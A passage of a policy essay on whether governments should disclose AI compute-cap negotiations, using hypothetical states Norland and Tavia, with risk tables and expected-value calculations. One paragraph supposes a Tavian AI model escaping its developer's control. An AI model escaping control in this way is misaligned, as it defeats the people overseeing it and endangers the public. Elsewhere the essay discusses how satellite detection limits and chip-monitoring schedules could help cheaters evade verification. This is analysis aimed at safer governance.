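These questions treat disclosure as a means to an agreement, but people might be entitled to know about the talks even if that makes agreement harder. They would suffer in a catastrophe, and a cap on compute would deny them some benefits of AI. If they know nothing about the talks, they can't object when their government trades away a safety rule for lower tariffs. Pozen argues that deep secrets conflict with American democratic values even when national security requires them. According to Unredacted (2010), a blog about freedom-of-information requests, he proposes general rather than specific disclosure to reduce the harm.

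The main objection to disclosure is that it could prevent an agreement that would protect the public. The objection is serious, but officials can use it to defend any secret, including one that hides their own incompetence, and the public has no way to check whether it is true. At a minimum, somebody outside the negotiating team, such as a few legislators from each party, needs to know enough to judge whether the secrecy is justified.

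The public's claim to know also depends on what the information is. Suppose Norland learns during the talks that a Tavian model has escaped its developer's control. Hospitals and banks need a warning so they can protect themselves, and the risk of annoying Tavia is a weak reason for silence. Norland can warn them about the danger without publishing the flaw that let the model out. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) similarly distinguishes between informing the public and giving trusted bodies more detail. It recommends that developers report early signs of dangerous capabilities when they first find them, before releasing a model.

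People have a strong claim to see the final terms before being bound by them, because that is their last chance to object. They have a much weaker claim to know whether Tavia's latest demand was for 150,000 or 160,000 chips.

### What is different about AI

A government can announce how many warheads it has without helping anyone build one, but it is harder to share facts about AI without helping others use it. Thurnherr notes that leaked test results could guide rivals or criminals towards research they had not thought promising, and that detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies could reveal the companies' weaknesses.

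The locations of some data centres are already known. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to find sites that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Naming one of these sites would tell Tavia little, but a complete list would be much more sensitive because it would include small sites and military ones.

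News of the talks could also move markets. A cap would reduce demand for chips, and even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which supports a strict cap, accepts that one would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Officials who knew about an announcement beforehand could profit from it, so governments should tell everyone at once, preferably when markets are closed.

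Publicity could even undermine the cap. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips. If Norland publishes a proposal for a cap that starts in two years, companies have two years to buy as many chips as they can. Norland could reduce the incentive to stockpile by proposing to count only chips each country held before the announcement and to require that any bought later go into monitored sites.

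Governments in these talks may also know less about AI models than the companies that build them. According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, no federal law specifically requires American companies to report AI safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and the White House accord did not add such a duty. In China, the government has broad power over companies but divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. Many of the experts work at institutes that can't demand access to a company's best models. Norland could therefore publicly accuse Tavia of hiding a dangerous model that Tavia's government did not know existed.

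Offers to cap compute go out of date quickly. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If Tavia offers a cap today, a developer could stay under it a year from now and still train a model that would take 3 to 60 times as much compute today. Tavia might reasonably withdraw the offer, and if Norland published it anyway, Norland would repeat Brazil's mistake with Obama's letter about Iranian uranium. Any published offer needs to state when it was made and when it expires.

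Finally, much of the technology for checking compliance with a cap does not exist yet. Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. For example, by one estimate, chips with built-in meters to count their calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Norland would achieve nothing by shaming Tavia for refusing these meters, because nobody can supply them yet.

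*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is somewhat more optimistic. It describes six approaches to verification, three of which rely mainly on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. These three need relatively little preparation, although it is unclear how well they would work. Careless disclosure would also harm them most, since a whistleblower is easy to identify when their report appears in a newspaper.

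### Proposals for limits and shared information

Most proposals for limiting compute set a threshold in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Outside monitored sites, they would also ban groups of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. These limits are very strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the compute they would allow.

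*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a more gradual approach, with a threshold a hundred times higher. Companies would notify their government before a training run above 10^26 FLOP, and might later need its approval. An international agency would check that countries enforced these rules, and only countries that did so could import the best chips.

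*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests an agreement in two stages. Restrictions would apply from the start, while governments worked out how well prepared the world must be before relaxing them. The first international agreement on the ozone layer, the Vienna Convention, imposed no binding limits on emissions, but AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. A two-stage agreement might also be easier to announce, because leaders could publish a simple initial limit before settling every detail.

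A smaller step would be for the United States and China to tell each other where their major AI data centres are and what their most advanced systems can do, as Barnett proposes. Each could then judge whether the other was close to building something dangerous, and both would get some practice for later verification. They may not have long to start, since Barnett argues that governments will get no clear warning before they lose the ability to restrain AI.

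Countries can share information with a rival without making it public. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged a database of the numbers, types and locations of their weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. They could publish their total numbers, but the treaty prohibited the United States from publishing Russia's detailed data. Under the earlier START treaty, the two sides also kept the detailed data classified and released totals twice a year, according to FAS's *New START Data Exchange*. Norland and Tavia could likewise exchange lists of their data centres and publish only how many chips each country has.

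*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends rules for shared security information that would also suit governments. Participants should define exactly what they will share, limit who can see it, and use it only to reduce risks. They should also keep safety separate from commercial matters, which would reduce companies' antitrust exposure.

Thurnherr sorts the information that national AI safety institutes might exchange into three groups of increasing sensitivity: "No Brainers", such as definitions of an AI incident; a "Gray Area", such as detailed testing methods; and "High Trust", such as test results for unreleased models. These institutes mostly belong to friendly countries, so rivals should be more cautious. But even the United States and China could publish a draft definition of an incident for their new channel at very little risk.

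### Disclosures ranked by risk

This table ranks what a government might reveal about talks on AI, from least to most risky. The ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement.

| What becomes public | Risk | What could go wrong | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| That talks exist | Low | Opponents and other countries start to object | A joint announcement without offers |
| A principle both sides have agreed | Low | Each side describes it differently | A single written text |
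| A compute threshold under discussion | Medium | It reveals a bargaining position, and companies buy chips early | A range of figures, or only the agreed one |
| The other side's private offer | High | Ratifiers punish the officials who made it | The disclosing government's own offer |
| Test results for an unreleased model | High | Rivals and criminals learn what to try | A general public warning, with details for the other government |
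| Chip inventories | High | Enemies learn about military sites | National totals |
| Monitoring methods in use | Very high | Cheaters learn what to avoid | The general design, without timing, placement or sources |

A low-risk disclosure can still be unclear, like Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which no written text accompanied.

Thresholds are harder to classify because the risk of disclosing one depends on whose figure it is. Researchers regularly publish suggested thresholds without harming any negotiation. But if a newspaper reports that Norland would accept a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Tavia learns what it can demand next.

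Disclosing monitoring methods carries the most risk because it is hard to reverse and can damage every later agreement that uses them. Complete secrecy would also be a mistake, because both countries need to trust the equipment and outside engineers can find flaws in it. Belfield describes a check in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to chips chosen at random. If a chip doesn't return a solution in time, someone may be using it for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is busy, not what it is computing. The governments can safely publish how the check works, but not which chips the auditor will test next week.

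Disclosing the limits of detection needs similar care. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. That rough figure is already public, but if Norland published the smallest site its intelligence agencies had found in Tavia, Tavia would learn how small to build to avoid detection.

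### An example with numbers

Suppose that an agreement would be worth 100 units to Norland. Tavia's leader has privately offered a cap of 150,000 chips with inspections, but says that the legislature would reject it. Norland's president is considering three options and estimates the value of each as

chance of agreement × value of agreement − cost of disclosure.

If an agreement is worth 100 units to Norland and secret talks have a 10 per cent chance of producing one, secrecy has an expected value of 10 units. Publishing Tavia's offer raises the chance to 25 per cent, but the breach of trust does 12 units of harm, mostly by damaging later talks, so publication has an expected value of 13. If the two governments jointly announce only that the talks exist, the chance is 18 per cent and the harm is 1 unit, so the expected value is 17.

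The president then remembers that secrets leak. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the secret talks leak, which would cut the chance of agreement from 10 to 5 per cent and also cost 12 units. Secrecy is now worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (5 − 12) = 3.2.

This makes secrecy look much worse, but the comparison isn't fair yet because the offers could also leak after a joint announcement. The table includes this possibility and several other changes to the estimates. Each row after the second changes the original estimates only in the way described.

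| Estimates | Secrecy | Publishing Tavia's offer | Joint announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| 40% chance of a leak from secret talks | 3.2 | 13 | 17 |
| The same leak risk after a joint announcement too, halving its 18% chance of agreement | 3.2 | 13 | 8.6 |
| Publishing gives a 15% chance, not 25% | 10 | 3 | 17 |
| A joint announcement gives a 5% chance, not 18% | 10 | 13 | 4 |
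| Agreement is worth 300, with costs unchanged | 30 | 63 | 53 |

Each option except secrecy ranks first in at least one row, and secrecy would rank first if both kinds of disclosure worked as badly as assumed in the fourth and fifth rows. Norland can't use the calculation to decide what to do unless it has some evidence for its estimates.

The 25 per cent may be too high, because in the nuclear cases no one-sided disclosure during a deadlock quickly produced the concession that the disclosing government wanted. In the original example, publishing beats secrecy only if it gives at least a 22 per cent chance of agreement, and beats a joint announcement only above 29 per cent. The 18 per cent may also be too high. Brown found that agreements became about half as likely after a host government acknowledged base talks, which is why the fifth row uses 5 per cent. But those governments usually had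 to worry about third countries, and a joint announcement by two rivals might go better.

Leaks may also do less damage than the example assumes. The SALT talks continued after the *New York Times* published the American position in 1971. If a leak did only 4 units of damage and didn't affect the chance of agreement, secrecy would be worth 8.4 units and a joint announcement 15.4, even with a 40 per cent risk of a leak under either option.

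The last row needs particular caution, because people who fear a catastrophe from AI may think the danger justifies publishing almost anything. If the harm from publishing stays fixed, publishing ranks above a joint announcement once an agreement is worth more than about 157 units. But the harm would probably grow too, because losing the channel for negotiating an agreement matters more when the agreement is more valuable. If the value of the agreement and the harm both triple, the original ranking doesn't change.

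The calculation also treats disclosure as a single choice, although Norland can take one step and see what happens. If a joint announcement fails, Norland can still publish the offer in the spring, but it can't make a published offer secret again. When two options look about equally good, Norland therefore has reason to choose the one that reveals less.

### Steps short of publication

Norland could begin by telling Tavia what it plans to publish and when. A week's notice would let Tavia correct mistakes, prepare its own legislators, or make the concession that Norland wants. Tavia could also use the week to publish its own version first, so Norland would need its statement ready. A warning is partly a threat, and it might do some of the damage of disclosure even if Norland never publishes.

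If the obstacle is what Tavia's legislators would accept, a confidential briefing is a more direct remedy. Norland can't easily brief them itself without seeming to bypass their leader, but it can give the leader permission to show them its offers. If such briefings raised the chance of agreement to 20 per cent and led to a loss of 2 units, they would be worth 18 in the original example, slightly more than the joint announcement. They would also increase the number of people who could leak the offers.

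Legislators don't usually need the complete negotiating record. In 2010 Republican senators asked for the New START record, and the Obama administration gave them a summary of the part about missile defence. Reif (2010), in *Sharing New START's Negotiating Record Is Unwarranted*, argued that the summary was enough. He cited a Senate committee's 1988 warning that routine access would "inhibit candor" and encourage negotiators on both sides to posture.

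Reif, who wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, also describes a case where access to a negotiating record was useful. In the 1980s the Reagan administration claimed that the ABM Treaty's negotiating record supported a looser interpretation that would allow more work on missile defence. Senators Sam Nunn and Carl Levin obtained the record and used it to argue that the claim was unfounded. A reasonable compromise would be to give most legislators a summary and let a few see the full record if they dispute what the text means.

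If neither side wants to make the first concession, a mediator can write a compromise and ask each government privately whether it would accept the text if the other did. The mediator announces the text only if both say yes. Otherwise, neither learns how the other answered. This procedure would have prevented the quarrel in 1983 over whether Nitze or Kvitsinsky had proposed cutting 572 warheads. However, it is difficult to find a mediator who understands the technology and whom two rival AI powers trust.

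The two governments could also agree on a readout such as "We are discussing limits on the computing used to train the largest AI models, and ways to verify them. We will meet again by 1 March." Legislators would then know what to ask about, and the public would have a date by which to expect news, without either learning who has offered what. If the governments announce a principle in the readout, both should publish the same definitions in both languages.

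Norland and Tavia can publish the rest later. START's rules in the US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* prohibited each side from publishing most of what the other reported about its weapons, and kept some items confidential for a set period. Norland and Tavia could agree at the start to release their offers after two years, but keep site locations and monitoring methods secret for longer. Two years may be long enough for offers, because an old compute threshold would be of little use in bargaining over a new one. Knowing that their offers will eventually be published would still make some negotiators more cautious, as it seems to have done at the Federal Reserve, but they would have less reason to posture for the press than if the offers were published immediately.
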